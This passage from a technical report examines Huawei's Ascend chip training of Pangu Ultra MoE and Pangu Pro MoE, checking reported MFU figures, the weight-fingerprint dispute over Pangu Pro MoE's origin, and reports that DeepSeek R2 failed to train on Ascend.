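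The model's 61 layers suit its 16-stage pipeline. The team split the model into 32 chunks, two per stage, and put two layers in each of 30 chunks. The 61st layer shares a chunk with the multi-token prediction layer, and the last chunk contains the output step and the loss calculation. As a result, no chunk takes much longer than two ordinary layers. In the simulation, the 61-layer model had nearly 15% higher training throughput than an otherwise identical model with 66 layers.

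The simulator measures only speed, so it can't show whether a faster shape makes a worse model. The paper cites a rule from earlier research for the best balance of depth and width, which gives about 70 layers for a model 7,680 wide. The team seems to have chosen a shallower model to suit the hardware. They didn't train a 70-layer version for comparison, so it's unknown whether the shallower design reduced quality.

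### What this means for other designs

Huawei could choose its model to fit the chip. A company that has already developed an architecture on Nvidia hardware has to either accept a slower run on Ascend or change its design and repeat experiments.

The simulation suggests that the penalty for the shape alone is moderate. One of the eight finalists had the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3: 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,168 and 256 routed experts. Huawei's model has the same shape, except that its hidden size is 7% larger. The paper puts the loss from a smaller hidden size at 4% to 25%, citing this pair and one other, but doesn't say which loss belongs to which pair. Even a 25% loss would make a run only a third longer, so training would be expensive but still possible.

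These figures assume software that handles both shapes equally well, and the software may well be the larger problem. *Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips* (2025) draws on 135 cases of performance tuning over three years. Its tuning system, Hermes, made training 3.05 times as fast for PanGu-α and 1.19 times as fast for an MoE model. If training for Huawei's own earlier model could be made three times as fast, an outside company's first attempt could easily run at a fraction of the speed the chips allow. Liu and colleagues report that China Telecom trained its TeleChat3 models on Ascend, so other designs can work, but a company should plan for months of tuning.

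### From 18.9% to 30.0%

The team started from an MFU of 18.9% and made four groups of changes. The paper gives the cumulative gain after each group, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Change | Combined gain over baseline | Resulting MFU | Gain from this change alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | – | 18.9% | – |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% | 15.8% |
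| Overlap of communication and computation | 28.6% | 24.3% | 11% |
| Host-side fixes | 49.2% | 28.2% | 16% |
| Fused operators | 58.7% | 30.0% | 6% |

**Recomputation and swapping.** Recomputing whole layers to save memory adds about a third to the arithmetic, and MFU doesn't count this extra work. The team instead recomputed only results that use a lot of memory but need little compute to recreate, such as the copies of tokens sorted by expert and part of the attention inputs. It moved some other results to the host computer's memory and fetched them shortly before the chip used them.

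**Communication.** The overlap depends on a new way of sending tokens to experts. In an ordinary All-to-All, a token travels separately to each of its eight experts, often over the slow links between servers. Huawei's hierarchical version first sends one copy of each token to each of the other three servers. The chips inside each server then pass the token to the right experts over their fast links. By the paper's count, this cuts traffic between servers from eight units per token to three. A copy is wasted when the server receiving it holds none of the token's experts, but this happens only about one time in ten if each of the eight experts is equally likely to be on any of the four servers.

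The team then scheduled the remaining traffic to coincide with computation. While the chips exchange tokens for one micro-batch in its forward pass, they compute the backward pass of another, and vice versa. DeepSeek used a similar method for V3 but kept two copies of the parameters in memory. Huawei avoided the second copy by building on the interleaved pipeline. It also split the backward pass through the experts into two calculations. The chips calculate the gradient for a layer's inputs first, because the previous layer's backward pass depends on it, and calculate the gradient for the layer's own parameters when they would otherwise be idle waiting for the network.

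The paper reports that 95% of communication now overlaps with computation, but this doesn't mean that the overlap recovered 95% of the lost time. It raised MFU by only 11%, less than the host-side fixes did.

**Host-side fixes.** Each server has CPUs that send the NPUs their operations. If the CPUs fall behind, the NPUs sit idle. The MoE layers make this likely, because the CPU needs the number of tokens each expert will receive before it can start the exchange. The team reordered the work so that the NPU had a long matrix multiplication to run during this step. It also removed other points where the CPU and NPU had to wait for each other, and tied processes to fixed CPU cores. The 16% gain did not depend on a faster NPU or network, which suggests that ordinary software overhead could slow an Ascend cluster considerably.

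New fused operators sort tokens by expert, restore their order afterwards, and add up gradients as part of the multiplication that produces them.

The team also moved experts between chips during training. A planner predicts each expert's load from its recent history and looks for a more even arrangement. When a layer becomes less balanced, the chips swap experts and the experts' optimizer states before the next forward pass. According to the paper, this cut imbalance between chips by 80% to 90% and raised MFU by a relative 10%. But the four changes in the table already account for the whole rise to 30.0%, so the 10% gain must either be part of the baseline or come from a separate test.

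### Checking the 30%

The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At six FLOPs per active parameter, each token needs 6 × 39 billion = 234 billion FLOPs, so the cluster performed:

1.46 million × 234 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second

This total is about 57 TFLOP/s for each of the 6,000 chips, which at 30% utilization implies a peak of about 190 TFLOP/s per chip. The baseline run processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, or 36 TFLOP/s each, which at 18.9% MFU also implies a peak of about 190. With chip counts of 6,144 and 4,096, both estimates are close to 185.

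That peak is far too low for a 910B, whose 64 GB versions are rated at 313 to 400 TFLOP/s. The results for the paper's small test model also seem to rule it out. The paper says this model has 4.2 billion parameters, but the listed dimensions add up to about 47 billion, with about 25 billion active, if its experts have the usual three matrices. Processing 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens in 3.40 seconds on 128 chips would then require about 183 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 99% of that peak and more than any real program achieves.

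Attention could explain part of the gap, since the rule of six leaves out the comparisons between tokens. How much they add depends on the length of the sequences. The paper doesn't give this for the full model, but it follows from other figures. The reported pipeline bubble is 18.98% without interleaving and 10.49% with two chunks per stage. For 16 stages, the standard formula produces these values with 64 micro-batches:

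15 ÷ (15 + 64) = 18.99% and 15 ÷ (15 + 2 × 64) = 10.49%

Each micro-batch contains two sequences, so 48 pipelines running 64 micro-batches each process 48 × 64 × 2 = 6,144 sequences per step. A step of 17.20 seconds at 1.46 million tokens per second covers 25.1 million tokens, or 4,087 per sequence. The true length is almost certainly 4,096. Since the throughput, step time and layout agree this closely, the problem is unlikely to be a misprint in the throughput.

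DeepSeek-V3 has the same number of layers and attention heads as Pangu Ultra MoE and was trained on sequences of the same length. DeepSeek's two MFU figures for V3, one counting full attention and one counting half, imply that full attention takes about 62 billion FLOPs per token. The table applies this estimate to Pangu Ultra MoE on 6,144 chips.

| What counts as useful | TFLOP/s per chip | Peak implied by 30% MFU | MFU at a peak of 313 (910B3) | MFU at a peak of 376 (910B2) |
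| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters only | 56 | 185 | 18% | 15% |
| Plus half of attention | 63 | 210 | 20% | 17% |
| Plus full attention | 70 | 234 | 22% | 19% |

Including attention closes less than half of the gap, even for the slower chip. The multi-token prediction layer, which the count of 39 billion active parameters may exclude, adds only a few percent more.

Recomputation is another possible explanation. The baseline and the final run imply the same peak, so a constant factor must separate Huawei's calculation from the usual one. If Huawei had counted the arithmetic that the chips actually repeated, the implied peaks should differ, because the final run repeated much less of it. Counting full attention, adding a third more arithmetic for a complete second forward pass, and using the 910B3's peak of 313 TFLOP/s gives an MFU of 30%. Huawei may have kept a formula that assumes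 full recomputation, but the match could be a coincidence. Huawei could also have used a measured, attainable speed instead of the rated peak.

The same check gives a much more consistent result for a test by CTyun. Its engineers trained Llama 3.1 405B on 1,152 Ascend 910B2s at 62 tokens per second per chip and reported an MFU of 44.2%, measured against the whole chip's peak. That throughput implies 151 TFLOP/s per chip, and dividing by the MFU gives a peak of 341 TFLOP/s. Counting attention raises the implied peak to about 355, within 6% of the rated 376. Each chip did more than twice as much useful arithmetic per second on this dense model as on Pangu Ultra MoE, with or without attention counted.

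The unexplained factor is the same before and after, so it does not affect Huawei's relative gain of 58.7%. Total throughput rose 2.4-fold, as expected from 1.5 times as many chips and a 1.587-fold gain in efficiency. But the absolute level of 30% is not safe to compare with other companies' figures.

### Comparison with Nvidia runs

Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, relative to the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. That model is dense, so Pangu Ultra is the better comparison for it. The two MoE runs in the table below are closer matches for Pangu Ultra MoE: DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and Beam, which Reflection described in *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026.

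| Model | Chip | Reported MFU | Peak in the denominator (TFLOP/s) | Attention in the reported figure | MFU from parameters only | Useful TFLOP/s per chip, parameters only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 30.0% | Not stated | Not stated | 15–18% | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | 43.7% | 989 (16-bit) | Full | 34% | 338 |
| Beam | Nvidia B300 | 21% | 2,250 | None | 21% | 473 |

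Huawei's reported utilization is higher than Reflection's, but Reflection's is higher when all three calculations count only parameters and use a rated peak. The gap to Beam is then small, and a team new to its hardware could plausibly have closed it with more tuning. DeepSeek's lead is larger, but it depends on FP8, which the 910B lacks. Measured against the FP8 peak, DeepSeek's 34% would be 17%, about the same as Huawei's result.

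The last column matters more to someone planning a run. An H800 did six times as much useful work per second as a 910B, and a B300 did more than eight times as much. Most of this difference comes from the chips themselves, so better software for the 910B could remove only part of it.

### The later claim of 41%

Huawei soon reported that it had raised the pre-training MFU from 30% to 41% in under a month, on a cluster of the ten-thousand-chip class, according to Zhao (2025), *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, an article dated 30 May on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Huawei extended its earlier changes by hiding expert traffic better, reducing waits for the host, managing memory adaptively and tuning more operators to Ascend. It also introduced a new step, reordering the training data so that all copies of the model have a similar amount of attention to compute.

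The rise from 30% to 41% is a relative gain of 37%. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei's paper on a smaller model, reports a 35% relative gain from the newer optimizations and mentions that they also help Pangu Ultra MoE, with details to follow. A gain of this size is plausible because the May paper already described finer overlap and new operators as work in progress. But the article gives neither a throughput nor a peak speed, so the 41% can't be tested with the check that exposed the problem with the 30%. If Huawei kept its method of counting, the conventional figure would be between 20% and 31%.

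The 41% utilization also can't apply to most of the run that produced the model, because Huawei already had a finished chat model when it reported 30%. The higher figure must come from a later test or from further training.

### Training data and results

The May paper gives no token count, and neither does Huawei's notice of the October release. Zhao mentions stable training on "over 18TB" of data. At four bytes per token, 18 terabytes of text is about 4.5 trillion tokens. That would be a third of what the dense model was trained on, which seems little for a flagship model, so the figure may be a slip for 18 trillion tokens. Huawei's later 505-billion-parameter model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, was trained on about 34 trillion, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei open sources 505B openPangu AI drops weights and code* (2026).

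If the run used 18 trillion tokens, it would need about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40% of the dense model's total. Without interruptions, it would take 143 days at 1.46 million tokens per second and 341 days at the baseline speed on 4,000 chips, so the optimizations and the extra chips would have saved more than half a year. With 4.5 trillion tokens, the run would take 36 days at the higher speed. Huawei published no dates or record of failures for either model.

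In Huawei's tests, the chat model scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 on seven of twelve general benchmarks, lower on three and the same on two. Most differences are under two points. The model scores 81.3 to DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and 75.3 to 71.5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It scores lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 64.3 to 65.9. If these scores are right, the chips' arithmetic was sound enough to train a model at the level of the best open models of early 2025. Outsiders have been able to run such tests since October 2025, and Huawei's example setup uses four servers with 32 Ascend chips.

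## Pangu Pro MoE: the dispute over whether it was trained from scratch

Pangu Pro MoE is the smaller of Huawei's two mixture-of-experts (MoE) models from 2025. Huawei released it on 30 June, and within days an anonymous group called HonestAGI used the published weights to argue that Huawei had not trained it from scratch. The group claimed that Huawei had converted Alibaba's dense model Qwen2.5-14B into an MoE model and continued its training, a process called upcycling. Huawei denies this, and the public evidence does not show who is right.

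### The model and its training

The model has 72 billion parameters and uses 16.5 billion of them for each token. According to *Pangu Pro MoE*, Huawei's technical report, the team trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. The first 9.6 trillion tokens were general text in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The other 3.4 trillion leaned towards science, code and worked reasoning, in sequences of about 32,000. By the rule of six FLOPs per active parameter, training took:

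6 × 16.5 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With active parameters rounded to 16 billion, the result is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Either figure is about an eighth of the computation for the dense Pangu Ultra. The report gives no throughput, dates or absolute MFU. If each chip did 56 to 76 useful TFLOP/s, the run would take seven to ten weeks without interruptions. The lower speed is the one calculated for Pangu Ultra MoE, and the higher speed adds the 35% gain Huawei later reported.

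The model's main novelty is how it chooses experts. An ordinary router picks the best experts for a token wherever they are stored, so with 64 experts on eight chips, it might choose three of a token's eight experts from one chip and none from another. *Pangu Pro MoE* simulated this with random routing and batches of 16 tokens, and the load was almost never even across chips.

Huawei divided the 64 experts into eight groups of eight and made the router pick the best expert in each group. If every chip holds one group, every chip does exactly one expert computation per token. For training, the team split the experts only two ways, so each half did four computations per token. The drawback is that the router can't send a token to two experts in the same group, even if those two suit it best.

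Within a group, one expert can still receive more tokens than another, so the team kept a mild penalty for uneven routing. Grouping more than halved the differences between chips in the running time of expert operations. Some difference remained, perhaps because a chip's speed also depends on how its tokens are divided among its experts.

The report gives each chip's peak speed as 256 TFLOP/s, the rating of the original Ascend 910, although the servers it lists contain 910Bs. This may help explain the puzzling MFU of Pangu Ultra MoE. If the team also used 256 TFLOP/s as the peak for that model, counting full attention gives an MFU of 27% or 28%. That is close to the reported 30%, so the outdated peak would explain most of the discrepancy.

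### The fingerprint

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the HonestAGI paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), describes a simple test. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices: query, key, value and output. The test calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. For a 48-layer model, this gives four curves of 48 points each.

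The test then rescales each curve to the same average and spread and calculates its correlation with the matching curve from another model. A correlation of 1 means the curves have the same shape. If the models have different numbers of layers, the test stretches the shorter curve.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. The paper also covers other Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the open MoE model OLMoE. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

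Yoon and colleagues also tested the method on models known to be derived from others. The curves hardly changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, and they stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled its Qwen-1.8B into an MoE model. The researchers also found that Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had similar curves in their feed-forward layers, while Qwen2.5-14B differed substantially from Qwen2-57B-A14B, another Alibaba model.

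The two models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Upcycling one into the other would have meant replacing part of the table that gives each token its internal representation. The paper suggests, without evidence, that Huawei filled in the missing entries with random numbers. It also contains careless errors, such as giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens on one page and 15 trillion on another.

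### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

Two teams that train models separately almost never end up with matching weights, even if they use the same data. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain why in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. A model can store the same knowledge in a vast number of equivalent arrangements, for example with its neurons in a different order. The random starting parameters determine the arrangement, and training does little to change it. If two large models match neuron by neuron, then almost certainly either one was built from the other or both were built from the same earlier model.

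But HonestAGI's fingerprint keeps only the spread of the values in each matrix, not their arrangement. That spread depends on choices that two teams could easily share, such as the architecture, the scale of the starting parameters and the optimizer settings. In addition, two curves that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly whatever caused the rise.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) present the most damaging evidence against the method in *Who Built This Model?*. They applied the same fingerprint to 27 pairs of unrelated models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. The average score was 0.74, and five pairs scored above 0.927. The highest score, 0.956, was for Meta's Llama 2 7B and an early DeepSeek model.

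The table compares the fingerprint with AWM, a method that matches up the layers of two models and compares the attention weights themselves.

| Relationship | Pairs | HonestAGI's fingerprint | AWM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated models | 27 | 0.48–0.96 | below 0.01 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.57–0.99 | 0.001–0.67 |
| Same base model, different post-training | 20 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |
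| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 0.927 | not tested |

The known derivatives all score at least 0.997, so 0.927 looks more like a high score for an unrelated pair. However, those derivatives had only been through post-training, which changes weights much less than 13 trillion tokens of further pre-training would. Mistral's MoE model Mixtral 8x7B is a closer comparison. Its AWM score with the dense Mistral 7B is 0.67, while no other pair in its row exceeds 0.09, so it probably inherited weights from that model. The fingerprint score for the same pair is 0.986. Much longer training could plausibly have lowered an upcycled model's score to 0.927.

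In the method's favour, Zhang and Goldstein report that it correctly classified 99.6% of cases on LeaFBench, a standard set of related and unrelated models. The method could reach this accuracy despite the high scores for unrelated pairs if the derivatives in the benchmark score close to 1, because a strict threshold would then separate the two groups. But such a threshold could well classify Pangu Pro MoE as unrelated.

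The architecture also suggests copying. Both models have 48 layers, a hidden size of 5,120, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so Huawei could have copied the attention matrices without resizing them. Huawei's report instead attributes these dimensions to a simulated search for shapes that run fast on Ascend. Some of the match is also unsurprising, because 40 heads of the usual size, 128, give a hidden size of 5,120, and many models use 8 key-value heads. Huawei couldn't have cut Qwen's feed-forward layers evenly into experts, because those layers are 13,824 wide and Huawei's experts are 1,344 wide.

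Together, the fingerprint and the matching dimensions are a good reason to investigate, but they fall well short of proof. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) treat the method with similar caution in *modelDNA*. Their lineage-testing tool combines the fingerprint with three other kinds of evidence and returns no verdict in unclear cases, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

### Huawei's reply

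Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, responded on 5 July 2025. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and claimed "key innovations in architecture design and technical features", according to *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters story in The Star. According to the story, Huawei also called it the first large model built entirely on Ascend chips. That can't be literally true, since Huawei had already described two earlier ones, PanGu-α in 2021 and Pangu Ultra in April 2025.

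HonestAGI had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's released code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Huawei did not dispute that it had used other developers' code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referenced open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei said all such components were properly licensed and marked.

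This reasonably answers the point about the notice. Developers often adapt an existing model's published code, and open-source licences commonly require them to keep the original copyright notice. The code defines the model's calculations, while the weights are the values learned in training, so borrowed code is only weak evidence of borrowed weights.

The denial rests on Huawei's word. The company has not published early checkpoints, which could have supported the denial. A model that starts from random parameters is useless at first and improves over trillions of tokens, while an upcycled one predicts text fairly well almost from the beginning. HonestAGI is also hard to question, because it deleted its analysis from GitHub and its author is unnamed. zhangxinyue reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

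### The anonymous insider account

On 6 July a long Chinese essay began to circulate, *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu". Its anonymous author claims to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and accuses a rival group inside the lab of repeatedly passing off other companies' models as its own. The essay makes separate claims about several models:

| Model | Origin, according to the essay |
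| --- | --- |
| First 135-billion dense model | Huawei enlarged its own 71-billion model |
| Second 135-billion dense model | The rival group continued training Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, with added layers |
| 230-billion dense model | Huawei started from scratch, and the run failed |
| Third 135-billion dense model (Pangu Ultra) | The author's team trained it from scratch on Ascend |
| Pangu Pro MoE | The rival group continued training Qwen2.5-14B |
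| One 718-billion MoE model | The rival group continued training DeepSeek-V3 |
| Another 718-billion MoE model | Other colleagues started from scratch and ran into many problems |

The author says the rival group told colleagues that it had made Pangu Pro MoE by enlarging its own 7-billion-parameter model, which would also contradict the technical report. The essay alleges that the group trained on dirty data to hide the model's resemblance to Qwen, and that this extra training used enough computing power to train a similar model from scratch.

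All of this is unverified testimony. The author names colleagues and describes offices, which suggests some familiarity with the lab, but provides no documents and says that part of the story comes from co-workers. The author had also read HonestAGI's accusation before writing the essay, so the two sources are not fully independent. The author also had a motive to praise Pangu Ultra and discredit a competing group. The claim about dirty data is especially hard to test, because it would explain away either a weak match or a strong one.

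On the hardware, though, the essay largely supports Huawei. It says that the company trains its large models mainly on Ascend, and that the rival group used Nvidia cards before moving to Ascend. It describes the first chips as full of bugs. They supported only FP16, a 16-bit number format with a narrow range, which made training less stable than with BF16, the format that later became standard.

The author is proudest of Pangu Ultra and says the team repeatedly rolled its training run back to an earlier state when gradients looked abnormal. If so, the smooth loss curve in Huawei's paper is partly the result of these rollbacks, which used chip time that the paper doesn't report.

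The essay doesn't say which of the two 718-billion-parameter models became Pangu Ultra MoE. The published model has a hidden size of 7,680, while DeepSeek-V3's is 7,168, so Huawei could not have loaded DeepSeek's matrices without enlarging them. This makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the essay describes several cases in which Huawei enlarged a trained model.

### What continued training would prove about Ascend

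Even if HonestAGI is right, Huawei may still have done a great deal of training on its own chips. Upcycling a model and then training it on 13 trillion tokens puts nearly the same load on a cluster as training from scratch. If the token count is accurate, the estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still hold, and the run would still be evidence that an Ascend cluster can sustain a long job.

In Huawei's tests, Pangu Pro MoE beats open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Good results from a model trained from scratch suggest that the chips' arithmetic, the software and the training recipe all worked. They would be much weaker evidence of this if Pangu Pro MoE was upcycled from Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, because part of its ability would then come from Alibaba's training. Alibaba says that it trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 14-billion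 model is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, presumably on Nvidia chips. That would be more than half of the computation behind Pangu Pro MoE.

Upcycling also skips the start of training, when parameters are random and change quickly. A team that begins with a good model doesn't have to show that its starting values and learning rate work on the new hardware. It can notice errors sooner, because it knows how well the model performed at the start.

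Pangu Ultra is therefore the better evidence on whether Ascend can support pre-training from scratch. It needed eight times as much computation, and even the insider who accuses Huawei of copying other models says it was genuine.

### What outsiders can check

The June 2025 release covered Pangu Pro MoE and a 7-billion-parameter dense model, both prepared for inference on Ascend, according to Liang's *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal*. Huawei later released more weights under the openPangu name, including the 718-billion model in October 2025 and the 505-billion openPangu-2.0-Pro in 2026. In September 2026 it published training code for the openPangu-2.0 family. According to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026), one package covers pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers,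 and another covers reinforcement learning.

The weights alone are enough for a much better lineage test than HonestAGI's. Zhang and Goldstein take the tokens that two models share, find the rotation that best aligns the models' internal representations, and calculate how likely such a good alignment would be by chance. Their method works even when the models have different tokenizers, as they do here. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares attention and feed-forward weights across different architectures, including MoE models. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with each other would cost about $30, excluding download time.

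A strong match in such a test would be close to proof of copying, but a negative result would not fully clear Huawei. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) examined code and mathematics models that Alibaba built by continuing to pre-train Qwen2.5. Their weights had changed so much that the study's block-by-block comparison no longer grouped them with Qwen2.5. Ritch's method also failed to detect the origin of a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then training it at length.

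Chen and colleagues did not include Pangu Pro MoE in their tests. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote in July 2026, a year after the dispute, that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers. That claim seems too strong, because Huawei and Alibaba had both published their weights, and computing the fingerprint takes little more than a standard deviation for each matrix. But it suggests that no neutral result had become widely accepted.

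An outside team with Ascend servers could use the training code for a different kind of check, by training an openPangu-2.0 model from random parameters for a few hundred steps and measuring the tokens processed per second. The team could then calculate MFU knowing the chip, its peak speed and how attention was counted, all of which Huawei's 2025 papers leave unclear. A longer run could show whether the loss falls as it should and how often the cluster fails.

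Recreating Huawei's finished models would require the training data and thousands of chips as well as the code. Nobody can tell from code released in 2026 which parameters Huawei loaded at the start of a run in 2025. By early December 2026, about ten weeks after the release, no outside team was known to have published a pre-training run that used the code.

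## DeepSeek R2: the reported failure to train on Ascend

On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times (FT) reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. R2 was the planned successor to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek had released in January. The story relies on unnamed sources and contains almost no technical detail, but a failed attempt is believable. It is also compatible with Huawei's success in training its own models, such as Pangu Ultra MoE, which Huawei had described in a paper three months earlier.

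### What the sources said

The FT attributed different claims to different people, but many retellings merged them. The table combines three of the fuller accounts, from insideHPC (*DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025), Tom's Hardware (*DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*) and The Decoder (*Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*).

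| Claim | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| After R1, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia chips | Three people with knowledge of the matter |
| DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when training R2 on Ascend, so it used Nvidia chips for training and Ascend for inference | The same three people |
| Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never managed a successful training run on Ascend | Unnamed sources |
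| The failure was a primary reason why R2 missed its planned release in May | One person familiar with the project |
| Chinese chips lag behind Nvidia's in stability, connections between chips and software | Industry sources |
| Huawei has "growing pains" but will catch up in time | Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley |

The complaints about stability, connections and software may not be about R2. The Decoder reports that industry sources were describing Chinese chips in general. Tom's Hardware instead lists these as the problems DeepSeek ran into, as does The Register, which Slashdot quotes in *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*. If The Decoder is right, nobody told the FT which problem stopped R2.

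The FT also didn't name the chip model, the size of the cluster or the stage at which the runs failed. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* names the 910C, but the fuller accounts don't. The stage matters most because "training R2" could mean pre-training a new model or only post-training an existing one. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a model it had already pre-trained on Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unknown whether R2 had been fully pre-trained. It is also unclear what counted as a "successful" run. The job may have crashed, run too slowly to be worth continuing, or produced a bad model.

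Nearly all of the dozens of headlines go back to the FT. SiliconANGLE (2025) credits the claims to Reuters, which makes it look as if a second news organisation had confirmed them. The research firm SemiAnalysis provides some separate support, as it also says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. It says it had already reported this in *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), published on 3 July, six weeks before the FT's story. However, SemiAnalysis may have spoken to some of the same people.

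None of these accounts quotes a response from DeepSeek or Huawei.

### Other explanations for the delay

On 26 June 2025, the technology news site The Information published a different explanation under the headline "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls". According to Tom's Hardware's summary of that article, a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips delayed R2. techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* draws on the same article but emphasizes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. The Day After AI's *DeepSeek Delays R2 AI Model Launch After Huawei Chip Training Challenges* adds that data labelling took longer than expected.

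These explanations are compatible with a failure on Ascend. A team that lost months trying to train on Ascend would have had less time to improve its model, and would have needed Nvidia chips just as the US government restricted H20 exports in April.

A shortage of Nvidia chips is a weak explanation on its own, however. Tom's Hardware puts DeepSeek's supply at 50,000 Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek needed only 2,048 H800s to train V3. Unless R2 was far larger or other work occupied the chips, DeepSeek had enough to train it. Liang's dissatisfaction is harder to rule out. If R2 wasn't good enough, DeepSeek might have delayed it whatever chips it used.

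### How failures stop a run

An unstable chip can crash, hang, slow down or return wrong numbers. Crashes are the easiest to count. The best public record comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training Llama 3.1 405B with 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78% of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults:

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between interruptions

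The cluster stopped so often only because it had so many GPUs. Each GPU, together with its share of the servers, cables and software, caused an interruption once every 5.8 years on average.

If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a cluster of 8,192 would have one every 6.2 hours. A hypothetical chip that fails three times as often would cause one every 2.1 hours, or nearly 12 a day. The loss of goodput also depends on how quickly the team recovers:

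share of time lost = time lost per interruption ÷ time between interruptions

The time lost to an interruption includes detecting the fault, restarting the job and repeating the work since the last checkpoint. On average, the repeated work is half the interval between checkpoints. Meta trained productively for more than 90% of the elapsed time despite 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance, so each one took up less than 17 minutes on average.

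| Cluster | Time between interruptions | Goodput lost at 15 minutes each | At 35 minutes each | At 60 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 chips, Meta's failure rate | 3.1 hours | 8% | 19% | 32% |
| 8,192 chips, Meta's failure rate | 6.2 hours | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| 8,192 chips, three times Meta's failure rate | 2.1 hours | 12% | 28% | 49% |

The 35-minute column assumes a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a 20-minute restart, which is near the middle of the range in CTyun's simulated faults on Ascend.

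Suppose a run needs 77 days of uninterrupted computing, the estimate for Pangu Ultra on 910B2s. If each interruption takes 15 minutes to recover from, tripling the failure rate lengthens the run from 80 days to 88. If each takes an hour, it lengthens the run from 92 days to 150. Fast recovery therefore matters as much as reliable chips, and a team new to Ascend would probably have recovered more slowly than Meta, whose engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days.

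A threefold failure rate is also within the range that companies have seen on Nvidia hardware. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a job that size would run for about 50 hours between failures, so Meta's smaller jobs failed about six times as often per GPU. A run can also survive losing a lot of time to failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier run that spent 56% of its time dealing with them.

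Ordinary crashes at three times Nvidia's rate would thus have made R2 late and expensive, but they don't easily explain why DeepSeek never completed a run. Faults that are harder to find explain it better. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on diagnosing communication problems, describes "gray failures", in which training halts without an obvious alert because one exchange of data is stuck. The chips then sit idle until somebody notices. Other faults slow a component without stopping it, and one slow component can hold back thousands of chips. *GREYHOUND* (2025) found that such slowdowns lasted from less than a minute to nearly ten hours and made large jobs take 1.34 times as long on average.

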